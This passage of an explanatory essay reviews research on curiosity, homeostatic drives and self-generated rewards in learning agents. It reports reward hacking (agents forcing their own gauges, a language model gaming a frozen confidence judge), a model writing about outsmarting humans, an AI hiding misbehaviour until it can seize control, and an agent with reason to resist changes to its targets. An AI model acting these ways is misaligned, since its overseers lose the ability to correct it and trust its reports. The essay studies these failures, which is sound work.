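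Ashby co-authored an earlier result of this kind, the good regulator theorem of 1970, which many people take to mean that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that the best controller responds in a fixed way to each situation. A controller that did the same thing in every situation would meet that condition.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the new theorem to agents that see only part of their world or choose partly at random, although random choices make the model recovered from the agent less accurate. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that an imperfect agent cannot keep its failure rate usefully low across all possible goals. Competence at some goals still guarantees an accurate model of the parts of the world that those goals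 involve.

The theorem doesn't imply that a robot trained only to collect cans will learn a model of the whole building, because the robot may never have to pursue any other goal. Keller and colleagues' standing agent, for example, produced a model that was of little use for running. The theorem shows that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent uses it to plan. It supports "Reward is enough" only when the task is varied enough that success requires achieving many different goals.

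### When the reward never arrives

All these agents received enough reward to learn from. Barto points out that in many problems the reward is zero until the agent completes a long sequence of actions. Suppose a robot chooses at random among four actions at each step, and only one sequence of ten leads to a reward. It will need about a million attempts to find that sequence. At a minute per attempt, that would take two years, and a sequence of 20 would take two million years. Every attempt before then earns zero, so the robot can't learn from the reward which actions are better.

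The task is hard because the robot gets no credit for partial success, which is also why Ashby's homeostat failed. If each correct action led to an unfamiliar room, curiosity would reward the robot for each one, and it would need about 40 tries in total to find the right action at all ten steps.

An agent that already understood rooms and doors might not need curiosity to explore. It could reason that an unopened door may lead to the reward, as the slot-machine player reasoned about the unfamiliar machine. But a beginner has learned nothing from its reward so far, and without curiosity it may never learn enough to plan its own exploration.

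Silver and colleagues accept that, over long streams of experience, "without intermediate feedback, learning is not possible", but reply that an agent can also learn by predicting future reward, by predicting what it will observe, and by watching others. Predicting reward doesn't help while the reward is always zero. Predicting observations can still improve the agent's world model, but only for the places it visits, and watching others helps only if they know what to do. The reply also weakens the claim, since the agent is now learning from signals other than its reward.

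Agents can get around the problem without curiosity. AlphaZero and the hide-and-seek teams began by playing opponents as weak as themselves, so they won often enough to learn. Gwern adds that an agent can learn from simulations, from a large fleet's accidents, or from recordings of people, who have already tried many things, including foolish ones. These methods work, but they move the exploration elsewhere. For example, an agent that learns from recordings of people can manage without curiosity partly because those people were curious.

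### Why the best reward may not be the designer's own

Evolution faced a similar design problem, since an animal that learned only from having offspring would learn far too late. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, treat reward as evolution's solution. They distinguish fitness, which is what the designer or evolution wants, from reward, which is what the agent learns from. For a given agent and range of worlds, the optimal reward function is

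r* = the reward function r with the highest average F(h)

Here h is the history of one lifetime in which the agent learns from r, and F is the fitness of that history.

In one of the experiments Barto, Singh and Lewis describe, the agent lives on a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms, with boxes in two of the corners. The boxes' corners vary between worlds but stay the same during an agent's life. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent must eat on that step or the food escapes. An open box has a one-in-ten chance of closing at each step. The agent is full for one step after a meal and hungry the rest of the time. Its fitness is the number of meals it eats.

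The researchers tested 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent was hungry and on the state of each box, but not on the agent's location. In one condition, agents lived for 10,000 steps and food was always available. In the other, they lived for 20,000 steps, and the boxes stayed empty for the first half, a kind of childhood in which the agents could only play. The table compares the best rewards with the best "food-only" reward, which could depend only on whether the agent had just eaten.

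| Situation | Best reward, food from the start | Best reward, food in second half | Best food-only reward, food in second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Full, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, a box half-open | 0.1 to 0.2 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.05 to −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In both conditions, the best reward made opening a box worthwhile for a hungry agent, even if it got nothing to eat. When food was available only in the second half of the agents' lives, opening a box merely reduced the penalty from −0.05 to −0.01, but this was enough to keep them running between the boxes and opening them during the first half. They had therefore learned the way between the boxes by the time food appeared. They went on using both boxes and ate more over their lives than agents with the best food-only reward, which mostly waited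 beside one box for it to close. A box took ten steps to close on average, and walking to the other one was usually quicker.

Too much interest in boxes was harmful, since some rewards led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time but not stop to eat. The small penalty for hunger also helped, even in the food-only reward. The agents' initial estimates of each action's value were close to zero, so the penalty soon made every action they tried look worse than those they had not tried, and they kept trying new ones.

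The experiment is good evidence that a designer can get more of what they want by rewarding something else. It is weaker evidence about curiosity, because the winning reward measures only whether a box is half-open, not surprise or learning. The search could find this reward because the researchers had included the state of the boxes among its options. The agents' interest in boxes was fixed, and it happened to be useful in every world in the experiment.

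Because the agents were limited, the designer's own goal was not the best reward to give them. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, studied this with a simulated bird that hunts worms at the ends of three corridors. Whenever the bird eats a worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor, and the bird can't see it until reaching the worm's square. The researchers combined a reward for eating with a novelty bonus of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place, and searched for the best mixture.

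| Agent | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 6.0 |
| Rewarded for eating only | 0.009 |
| Best mixture (weight 0.147 on eating, 0.989 on novelty) | 74.5 |
| Keeps track of where the worm could be | 115.3 |

A simulated bird rewarded for exactly what its designer wanted ate less than one that wandered at random, while a bird rewarded mostly for novelty ate thousands of times more. But the best bird remembered which corridors it had already checked. In a version where the bird could see the worm, mixing the two rewards helped birds that planned a few steps ahead. It didn't help those that planned eight or more steps ahead, because they could already plan a path to a meal from anywhere.

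Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would never need a reward other than its designer's goal. This largely reconciles the two sides: a task reward may be enough for an agent that can already remember, plan and reason about what it doesn't know, while extra rewards help an agent that can't yet do these things. Silver and colleagues allow for this by accepting, in a footnote, that an agent's internal reward may differ from the design goal it serves.

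### What happens when exploring no longer helps

Two agents can explore the same building in the same way, one because it is looking for cans and the other because it is curious. Their behavior differs once exploring no longer helps with the task. Suppose the slot-machine player has pulled the unfamiliar machine 99 times and found that it always pays 1. A third machine appears, and the player knows that it pays 0.3. An agent trained only on task reward has no reason to pull it. If the agent also receives the novelty bonus 1/√N, the first pull of the new machine is worth 0.3 + 1 = 1.3, while the hundredth pull of the machine that pays 1 is worth 1.1. The agent therefore tries the new machine and gives up 0.7 of task reward.

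Psychologists used a similar test on animals. If curiosity were only a habit learned because exploring leads to food, it should fade when the food stops. Singh, Lewis and colleagues report that animals are still drawn to explore when exploring is no longer linked to food, and that rats will cross an electrified grid to reach unfamiliar places. Children also explore soon after birth, before they could have learned that it is useful. This is good evidence that animals value exploration itself, whatever the evolutionary reason.

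Either kind of agent can stop exploring at the wrong time. In some of Rentschler and Roberts's trials, the agent found the goal early by luck and explored no further, so it could miss a shorter route. A curious agent may keep putting effort into learning things its designer doesn't need. The bird's novelty bonus never runs out, because every action becomes novel again if the bird goes long enough without doing it. This continued exploration is one reason for proposals such as Steven Byrnes's to switch curiosity off once an agent has learned enough.

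The contrast is clearest for agents that work out each time whether exploring is worthwhile. A network that has only learned to explore during training may keep exploring in a world where it is useless, because nothing in its training taught it to stop there. To find out which kind of agent they have, engineers would need to test it where exploring has a downside and can't improve its score.

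## When does a drive teach something the designer did not want?

A drive teaches something unwanted when the agent can satisfy it in a way that the designer would reject. Curious agents have learned to play beside objects that can kill them, and simulated rats with a homeostatic drive have learned to take more and more cocaine. Language models rewarded for their own confidence have become confidently wrong. Task rewards also teach unwanted behavior, so a failure is evidence against drives in particular only if an agent with a task reward would have avoided it.

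### Attraction to danger

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores underground rooms full of deadly obstacles and seldom scores. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* describes an agent that received both the game score and a bonus for unfamiliar images. It often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. But once it had collected all the points it could reliably get, it frequently settled into playing with hazards, jumping back and forth over a moving skull, moving in between laser gates, and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!, another game.

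They tentatively suggest that dangerous situations stay novel because they are hard to reach and so rare in the agent's experience. A player who stands next to a skull usually dies within moments, so the bonus network gets few close-up images of skulls to learn from, compared with thousands of images of a safe corridor. Their record of one episode fits this explanation, since the bonus jumped when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy.

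The researchers' treatment of death also encouraged risk. They let the curiosity reward continue past "game over", because a curious player who dies can still see new things in the next game. Suppose staying put is worth 6 points of future novelty, and a risky jump has an even chance of reaching a room worth 10. If death ends everything, the jump is worth 5 points on average and the agent stays put. If death only sends the agent back to the start, where it can still expect 4 points, the jump is worth 7 and the agent takes it. When trained without the game score, agents whose curiosity reward continued past death found more rooms than agents whose curiosity reward ended there. A designer who makes death final would probably get a more careful agent that explores less.

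The researchers did make death final for the game score, because otherwise an agent could collect a reward near the start, kill itself, and repeat this forever. That failure would not involve curiosity, but the skull-jumping does, because an agent rewarded only for points has no reason to approach a skull when there are no points to gain.

Resetting a game undoes almost any mistake, but some mistakes in Montezuma's Revenge last until the game ends. The first level has four keys and six doors. Each key can open any door but works only once, and the player needs two keys for the last two doors. Opening the nearer doors gives an immediate reward, so the agent usually used its keys too early and only rarely happened to save two.

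### Exploring when mistakes are permanent

Outside games, some mistakes are permanent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that a very thorough explorer, one guaranteed to become optimal in any world a computer could simulate, will eventually make one. "Optimal" here means doing as well as possible from the agent's current position, so an agent at the bottom of a pit is optimal if it does the best it can from there.

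The theorem needs one assumption, that the true world offers no way to get almost the maximum reward forever. Under that assumption, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent will end up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent that can act freely in the real world can usually find some way to destroy itself.

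The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose the agent has tried some course of action 100 times and will never try it again. There is a possible world that looks the same so far, but where the 101st try leads to maximum reward forever. An agent guaranteed to become optimal in every world can't ignore that possibility. The same argument applies after any number of tries, so the agent must try everything infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps coming up.
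2. If one of those courses of action has at least a chance ε of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 1% risk, this is about 37% after 100 tries and 0.004% after 1,000, and it approaches zero as the tries continue.

As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. An agent covered by the theorem would have to jump to find out, even if it also thought flying was unlikely.

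The theorem covers agents that maximise an ordinary reward, as long as they have the guarantee, so it is not specifically about curiosity, despite the paper's title. The danger comes from requiring thorough exploration, whichever signal produces it. Of the three such agents that Cohen and colleagues discuss, two explore to gain information, but the third uses Thompson sampling and has no curiosity bonus.

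Without that demand, an agent can decide that exploring is no longer worthwhile. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of ½. Another gives 0 at first and switches permanently to 1 at an unknown time, but there is an even chance that it never switches. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward has fallen to 1 in 103, and another try is worth at most about 0.455. A sensible agent then stops trying the uncertain action, even though it may miss a permanent improvement.

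The theorem shows that "explore until you are sure" is a dangerous instruction in a world with traps, and that designers need to aim for something weaker. It is not a forecast of how real robots will behave, because no robot is guaranteed to become optimal in every computable world, and the proof allows an unlimited number of tries.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. They tested an approximation of Mentee on a grid of 100 squares, each with a one-in-five chance of holding a trap. An agent that fell into a trap lost 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise wandered at random. Mentee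 handed over control on about 7% of steps and scored higher than the mentor and all three thorough explorers, which kept exploring until they fell into traps.

A mentor who moves at random is easy to beat, so the experiment mainly shows that relying on a mentor's caution works. The guarantee is also limited to exploration. Mentee explores safely if the mentor is safe, but when it pursues reward on its own, it may still enter a trap if it wrongly expects a new situation to resemble an old one.

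*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that asks for help and can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. The paper proves that, under standard assumptions, the agent's shortfall in reward and its number of questions both grow more slowly than the time it spends acting. If the number of questions grew with the square root of time, for example, the agent would ask 100 in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million, so the rate would fall from 1% of steps to 0.1%.

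*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has nobody to ask for help and can either act or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent's best protection is to abstain when a situation looks unfamiliar and to learn from situations that resemble what it knows. If every situation is far from anything familiar, no method can both learn safely and do well.

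Under this rule, Plaut's agent holds back from the unfamiliar, which is nearly the reverse of what a novelty bonus rewards. An agent that receives a novelty bonus in a dangerous place therefore needs a separate source of caution.

### A homeostatic learner on cocaine

*Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) presents a model in which a homeostatic drive works as designed and still produces addiction. Such a drive seems less likely to lead an agent into danger, since it rewards the agent for keeping its body in order. The model answers an objection that an *eLife* editor raised when Keramati and Gutkin submitted their theory to the journal, which was that people overeat and take drugs, and this looks like the opposite of homeostasis.

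Their model adds two effects of cocaine to the drive-reduction reward. A dose is rewarding because it quickly raises an internal variable, probably linked to dopamine activity deep in the brain, towards its set point. Each dose also raises the set point slightly. The variable falls as the body clears the drug, but the set point takes much longer to recover, so the next session starts with a larger deficit.

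This explains a well-known experiment. Rats that could press a lever for cocaine for one hour a day kept their intake low and stable. Rats with six hours a day took more and more, until their intake was 200% above that of the first group. Suppose the set point rises by 7 units for every hour of access and falls by 1 for every hour without, but never below its original level:

| Daily access | Rise | Possible fall | Net change per day |
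|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7 | 23 | 0 (full recovery) |
| 3 hours | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| 6 hours | 42 | 18 | +24 |

The figures are only illustrative, but they give a threshold of three hours, the same as in Keramati and colleagues' simulations. Experiments with rats had already shown that intake does not escalate below some minimum length of access. The model also makes a prediction that would be easy to check. In three-hour sessions, rats new to the drug should not escalate their intake, while rats that have already escalated should stay at their higher level.

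A higher set point leads to higher intake because the body clears the drug faster when its level is higher. If the body removes a tenth of the drug every ten minutes, an animal must replace 1 unit in that time to stay at a level of 10, and 2 units to stay at 20.

The model also reproduces behaviour that resembles compulsion. When researchers paired each dose with an electric shock, both groups of rats soon pressed the lever much less. After the shocks stopped, the rats accustomed to six-hour sessions returned to their old rate within 45 minutes, while the others still pressed less after three sessions. In the simulation, both kinds of agent expect the shocks to continue. Only the agent with the raised set point has a deficit large enough to make an occasional press worth the expected pain, so it is more likely to discover that the shocks have ended.

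The model produces relapse without an extra mechanism. An agent that presses the lever in vain while sober learns only that the lever does nothing in that state. It hasn't learned this for the drugged state, so a single free dose makes it start pressing again. Ten days of free doses followed by useless presses stop this pressing too, but the set point stays high. The model therefore predicts that if the lever worked again, intake would return to its escalated level within one six-hour session.

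### How good is the evidence for the cocaine model?

A model can easily fit known results if its set point can move and can't be observed. Keramati and colleagues admit that nobody can measure the animal's deficit except through its drug-taking, and an editor could fairly complain that such a theory can explain anything. Their best reply is an experiment for which rival models predict different results.

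In their model, an animal keeps its drug level around the set point, so it waits until the level is low enough that a dose won't take it too far over. Suppose the set point is 100 and a dose adds 16. The animal takes a dose at 92, which raises the level to 108. If the experimenter secretly cuts the dose to 2, the animal still waits until 92, but the dose raises the level only to 94, so it takes several more in quick succession to get back to 100. In earlier homeostatic models, animals took a dose as soon as the level fell to 100. These animals would never be far below the set point, so a smaller dose would lead them to take doses more often, but without an initial burst.

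The researchers cut the dose to an eighth partway through a session with 21 rats. The first two gaps between doses after the cut were significantly shorter than the gaps between the tenth and the twentieth, as the new model predicts. This is good evidence that rats regulate their drug level around a target, but weaker evidence that the target rises with use, because the test took place within a single session.

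Under the model, cocaine should be rewarding only to an animal that already has a deficit, yet most laboratory rats learn to take it. Keramati and colleagues suggest that a bare cage leaves rats short of stimulation. They cite the Rat Park experiment, in which rats in a large, varied colony drank much less morphine than rats caged alone. Many later studies also found that companions, new objects or other rewards reduce drug-taking. These results support enrichment as a remedy, but they don't necessarily show that rats take drugs because they lack stimulation, since any reward learner will take less of a drug when it has a better alternative.

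Addiction can arise without homeostasis. *Addiction as a computational process gone awry* models it in an ordinary reward learner, which compares each reward with what it expected and adjusts its estimate by part of the difference. Learning therefore stops once the reward is fully expected. In the brain, dopamine appears to carry this difference. In the model, the drug adds a burst of dopamine that no expectation can cancel. If the burst keeps the difference at 5 points or more and the learner adjusts by a tenth of it, the drug's estimated value rises by at least 0.5 with every dose, without limit.

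Any reward learner can fail when something in the world acts directly on its learning signal. The moving set point is a problem specific to homeostatic learners, and it is easier to fix in a machine than in a brain because an engineer can keep the set point constant. A simulated rat with a constant set point would take enough to reach its target and then only enough to stay there, roughly as rats with one-hour sessions do.

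### Misreading the body

A homeostatic agent can overeat because of a bonus for tasty food, like the one Keramati and Gutkin tested, or because it misreads its own internal state. If the office robot's gauge read ten points too low, the robot would keep charging until its battery reached 90%, when the gauge would show the target of 80%.

Uchida, Hikida and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneous appetite patterns in depression*, studied a different error, in which an agent senses its deficit too weakly or too strongly. Their simulated agent starts hungry, with 100 units of a nutrient and a set point of 200, and at each step either eats or does nothing. The researchers multiplied the deficit by a constant before the agent computed its drive. When the constant was 0.3, the agent ate less often and spent more time in need. Exaggerated hunger made each meal more rewarding, and the researchers report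 that it also impaired goal-directed behaviour. They compare the two errors to the loss and gain of appetite seen in people with depression.

The weakly sensing agent fails partly because of how it chooses actions. With one nutrient, multiplying the deficit by a constant multiplies every reward by a constant too, so the set point and the best choice stay the same. An agent that always took the best action would eat exactly as before. Uchida and colleagues' agent chooses partly at random, and smaller differences in value influence its choices less. Weakening its sense of the deficit therefore has the same effect as making its choices more random, which an engineer could correct by rescaling the rewards. Rescaling would not correct a gauge that is ten points off, because that error changes the target itself.

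### Showing oneself what one wants to see

A robot that can reach its own gauge has a quicker way to satisfy its drive than finding a charger. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau considered what ideal agents would do with a device that sits between them and the world and changes their observations in any way they choose. They compared four kinds:

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it keep using the device? |
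|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward it observes | Yes, to show itself the highest reward at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that its goal has been reached | Yes, to show itself a goal already reached |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its observations | Yes, to make every observation predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out possible worlds | No, because the device hides the world |

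The first three agents share a weakness because each scores its own observations, which the device controls. The knowledge-seeking agent also scores observations but gains nothing from one it arranged itself. Suppose a lamp outside is equally likely to be red, green, blue or yellow. Looking straight at it gives the agent 2 bits of information. Looking through the device after setting it to show red gives the agent none, because it already knows what it will see.

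Unlike the prediction-seeking agent, an agent driven by prediction-error curiosity is rewarded when its predictions fail. It could set the device to scramble its view, and the unpredictable input would keep rewarding it, as a noisy television would. An ideal agent rewarded for information gain would be protected in the same way as Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker.

A homeostatic drive offers no such protection. Suppose the office robot's charge is 20 points below its set point of 80%, it needs three steps to reach a charger that fills the gap at once, and γ is 0.9. Charging earns a reward of 0.81 × 20 = 16.2, while forcing the gauge to read 80% earns the full 20 immediately. The battery will soon run flat, but the gauge will still read 80%, so the robot never receives a penalty and no other plan can earn it more reward.

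Goal-seeking and reward-seeking agents also use the device, so this weakness is not specific to drives. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Bill Hibbard proposed that an agent should instead score the state of the world as inferred by its world model. An agent that understood the device would then know that forcing the gauge leaves the battery empty. This remedy depends on the model being accurate and harder for the agent to change than the gauge.

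Ring and Orseau's comparison is a thought experiment about agents with unlimited computing power, and real agents may never discover such a device or learn to use it. The knowledge-seeking agent may also be unsafe even though it keeps observing the real world. Two of the explorers that are doomed under Cohen and colleagues' theorem seek information in the same way as an agent that Orseau later helped design.

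### Helping one person at another's expense

Empowerment is the amount of control that an agent's actions give it over its environment. It appeals to designers of assistants because more options are usually better than fewer, so an assistant that increases a person's empowerment can be useful without knowing what the person wants. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025) tested this idea in simulated grids with more than one person. Assistants trained to increase one person's empowerment could greatly reduce another person's rewards and control over the environment.

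Suppose Ann stands on a square where boxes block two of her four moves. She can make either of the other two moves or stay in place, so her empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Bob is at the end of a passage with one way out. He can leave or stay, so his empowerment is 1 bit. The assistant can pull away one of Ann's boxes, but the only place to put it is in Bob's exit. An assistant rewarded only for Ann's empowerment will do this because it raises hers to 2 bits, even though it traps Bob and lowers his to 0.

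Part of this failure would occur with any reward that leaves Bob out. An assistant rewarded for bringing Ann her coffee would also move the box if it stood between her and the coffee, but it would have no reason to move a box that was not in the way. The empowerment signal adds to the failure because it leads the assistant to trap Bob even when this only gives Ann a move she may never make. The assistant doesn't know what Ann wants, so it can't tell which options are worth having.

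In the study, rewarding the assistant for both people's empowerment reduced the harm, but the assisted person earned less. In the example, the total is 2.58 bits before the box moves and 2 bits afterwards, so this assistant would leave the box alone. An assistant rewarded for the total can still sacrifice one person for the other. If shutting Bob in also put Ann within reach of a dial with 16 positions, her empowerment would rise to 4 bits, and the assistant would trap him because the total would be higher. Rewarding the assistant for the smaller of the two values would protect Bob here, but the assistant would then ignore Ann whenever Bob had less control than she did.

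### Language models that grade themselves

Developers usually improve a language model's reasoning by rewarding it for correct answers, which requires problems with known answers. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced Intuitor, a method that rewards the model for its own confidence instead.

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and at each point it gives a probability to everything in its vocabulary. Intuitor measures how far these probabilities are from being equal:

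self-certainty = average over the answer of KL( uniform ‖ model's probabilities )

With a two-word vocabulary, the score is 0 bits when the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, 0.74 bits when they are 0.9 and 0.1, and 2.33 bits when they are 0.99 and 0.01. The score does not depend on which word is right. For each question, the program draws several answers and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

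Intuitor did as well on mathematics tests as the same training method using correct answers, and it did better at writing code. This is surprising because the model received no information about which answers were right. Agreement among a model's answers can provide a similar signal, if a program gives the model the same question many times and rewards the most common answer.

Suppose that on 70% of questions, a model gives the right answer six times out of ten. On the other 30%, it gives the same wrong answer six times out of ten and the right answer the other four. Its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, its accuracy rises to 70%, but it now gives the same wrong answer every time on the remaining 30% of questions. The gain comes from knowledge the model already had, and the reward strengthens these errors and cannot correct them.

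*No Free Lunch* (2025) found that rewards based on a model's internal signals improved performance at first, sometimes as much as rewards for correct answers did, but that further training pushed performance below its level before training. Models that had already been trained to follow instructions gained little even at the start. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewarded a model for agreeing with itself and found the same early rise, followed by a sudden collapse. The model eventually learned to give one fixed answer to every question, which earned the full reward because its answers always agreed.

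This failure came from the signal, since a reward for correct answers would have made the fixed answer worthless. A more general failure appeared in experiments with Intuitor when a frozen copy of the model judged confidence. The model learned to raise its score by appending a problem it had already solved to its answer. Any fixed judge, human or machine, invites this kind of exploitation. Letting the judge change along with the model prevented it in these experiments.

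Some of the early gains may also have little to do with confidence. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) trained a Qwen model built for mathematics with random rewards. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers. Models from other families did not benefit in the same way. Training seems to have brought out habits the Qwen model already had, such as reasoning in code. Since much of the work on self-generated rewards used Qwen models, a convincing test needs a random reward for comparison and models from several families.

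All of these experiments date from 2025, and the best models have since become far more capable. A stronger model is right more often when it is confident, so it should gain more from such training and perhaps collapse later. But even a very capable model can still get the maximum reward for agreement by always giving the same answer.

### Tasks that a model sets itself

*Absolute Zero* (2025) let a language model choose its own problems but kept an outside check on the answers. As proposer, the model writes small programming puzzles, such as predicting what a program will output, finding an input that gives a certain output, or writing a program that fits some examples. It then tries to answer them as solver, and a computer runs the programs to check the answers.

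The proposer receives no reward if the solver always fails or always succeeds. Otherwise, its reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, so it receives 0.875 when the solver gets one attempt in eight right. The puzzles therefore become harder as the solver improves, much as a reward for learning progress moves an agent on to new material. The system trained without any problems written by people, yet it outperformed comparable models trained on tens of thousands of them.

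Because a computer checks the answers, the model can't raise its score by being consistently wrong. The proposer's signal is weaker because it can be the same for a puzzle that teaches something and one that is merely convoluted, as long as the solver occasionally gets the convoluted one right by luck.

The researchers also reported an "uh-oh moment", when a version based on Meta's Llama model wrote, while devising a puzzle, that the aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. One such passage is poor evidence that the model had acquired that goal, because the model was rewarded for puzzles that the solver usually failed, and language about outwitting an opponent fits that role. It is better evidence of a gap in supervision, since the computer checked whether the programs ran and the answers were right, but nothing in the reward discouraged the model from reasoning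 this way. The researchers concluded that such systems still need human oversight.

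## Are agents with satisfiable needs safer than unbounded maximisers?

Agents with satisfiable needs can be safer than unbounded maximisers, but a finite target does not by itself make an agent stop. A maximiser always prefers more of what it values, while a homeostatic agent has a level at which it has enough. Even at that level, however, a homeostatic agent may try to make sure it will have enough in the future, and it can keep preparing indefinitely.

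### The case for having enough

In a well-known thought experiment, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips takes over factories and then everything else, because one more paperclip is always an improvement. Roland Pihlakas and a co-author who goes by Three Laws (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, object that living things don't behave like this. For an animal, too much food or warmth can be as dangerous as too little. They propose giving AI systems homeostatic goals too, with a reward such as

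r = −[ w₁(target₁ − actual₁)² + w₂(target₂ − actual₂)² + … ]

where each weight w sets the importance of one need. If an AI has a target of 100 paperclips and a weight of 1, making 99 or 101 gives a reward of −1. Making 200 gives −10,000, the same as making none. This is stricter than "mild optimisation", a name for designs in which the agent doesn't try too hard. A mild optimiser may stop at 100 paperclips, but a homeostatic agent also has a reason to avoid making 200.

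Squaring also prevents a surplus of one thing from making up for a shortage of another. Suppose an agent needs 10 units of food and 10 of water. If its reward were the total, 20 units of food and no water would be as good as 10 of each. With the squared formula, 10 of each gives a reward of 0, while 20 units of food and no water gives −200. Because large shortages count for more, the agent turns to its most urgent need first.

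Pihlakas expects these properties to prevent extreme behaviour, because a huge effort towards one target would pull the agent away from the others. However, they protect only the things that have a target. An assistant with set points for Ann's coffee and its own battery could still shut Bob in a corridor, since doing so would not affect any of its needs. The essay therefore suggests including needs such as not harming the people in charge.

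A homeostatic agent has no reason to act when every variable it regulates is at its target. Because it rests after finishing its task, it has less opportunity to do damage than an agent that keeps looking for improvements. Pihlakas thinks that even a serious mistake by a homeostatic agent would be less likely to affect a whole country.

Pihlakas also expects a homeostatic agent to accept correction, because it treats its set points as subject to change and so has little reason to plan far ahead. But this depends on how the agent scores the future. Suppose the office robot's target is 80% charge and engineers plan to lower it to 50%. If the robot scores the future by today's target, it will lose 30² = 900 points at every step spent at 50%, which gives it a reason to stop the engineers. If it scores each moment by the target in force at the time, it has no such reason, but whenever its battery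 is at 50%, it would gain by persuading the engineers to lower the target sooner. Pihlakas wants agents neither to resist changes to their targets nor to bring them about, and accepts that the details still need work.

An unreachable target causes a different problem. Suppose one variable is 50 units from its target and slips back as fast as the agent repairs it. Under the squared formula, each unit of repair earns 99 points, while a unit of progress on a need that is 2 units short earns 3. The agent will neglect its other needs for a target it never reaches. Pihlakas therefore thinks agents must sometimes abandon a need, which the formula alone does not allow.

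### A more predictable partner

Supporters of homeostatic agents also expect them to be easier to work with, because people can foresee when such an agent will turn against them. A thirsty agent may betray a partner who stands between it and water, but the partner can see that it is thirsty. Businesses already manage ordinary self-interest in people with locks and audits, since they know roughly what tempts people to steal. A paperclip maximiser, however, might cooperate for decades and then turn on its partner because it calculates that doing so will eventually yield 0.01% more paperclips. The partner would need to understand the agent's forecast of the distant future to anticipate that.

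A maximiser could pretend to be homeostatic. Supporters think this would be hard, because the maximiser would have to work out which needs to imitate and keep deciding whether to stop pretending. Critics answer that it could copy real homeostatic agents and reconsider only when a rare opportunity arose. The critics are right that good behaviour in ordinary conditions can't show whether an agent is pretending. Supporters argue more convincingly that training would put little pressure on an agent to acquire a long-term goal, or to become good at pursuing it, if that goal almost never affected its reward.

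*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* applies the idea of satisfiable needs to AI systems that already want things their developers did not choose. In its example, developers catch an AI called Alex misbehaving and train against it. Each round produces a more patient or better hidden version of the same strategy, until Alex is confident enough to seize control. If the developers instead credibly promise to satisfy whatever Alex wants that they can easily provide, Alex has a reason to reveal those preferences honestly and less reason to take control. The proposal works best if the preferences can be satisfied permanently. If Alex also wants to be sure that nobody will ever withdraw what it has, a small gift may not be enough.

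### Does a set point make an agent stop?

Critics of homeostatic designs raise the case of an agent that is in balance but foresees a shortage. If it tries to make future imbalance as unlikely as possible, they argue, it is still an unbounded maximiser, because it maximises its chance of staying in balance.

Supporters answer that an agent can reduce a risk that is too high without trying to minimise it. For example, suppose two agents each need 10 units of fuel and have exactly 10. Each faces an 8% risk of a shortage in the coming month, and every spare reserve it builds halves that risk.

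| Spare reserves | Risk of a shortage | Reduction from the last reserve, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | – |
| 1 | 4% | 4 |
| 2 | 2% | 2 |
| 3 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 | 0.008% | 0.008 |

Two agents have the same set point of 10 units. One minimises the risk of falling below it, so it keeps building reserves, because each new reserve halves the remaining risk. The other acts only when the risk is above 5%, so it builds one reserve and stops. Since the set point is the same, the second agent's safety comes from the rule that tells it when to stop preparing.

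Most homeostatic agents built so far have no such rule. Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximises drive-reduction reward minimises its total discounted deviation, so the critics' description fits it. These agents have been harmless partly because their worlds offer few ways to prepare. For example, a simulated animal in a field of food balls has no way to build a warehouse to store them.

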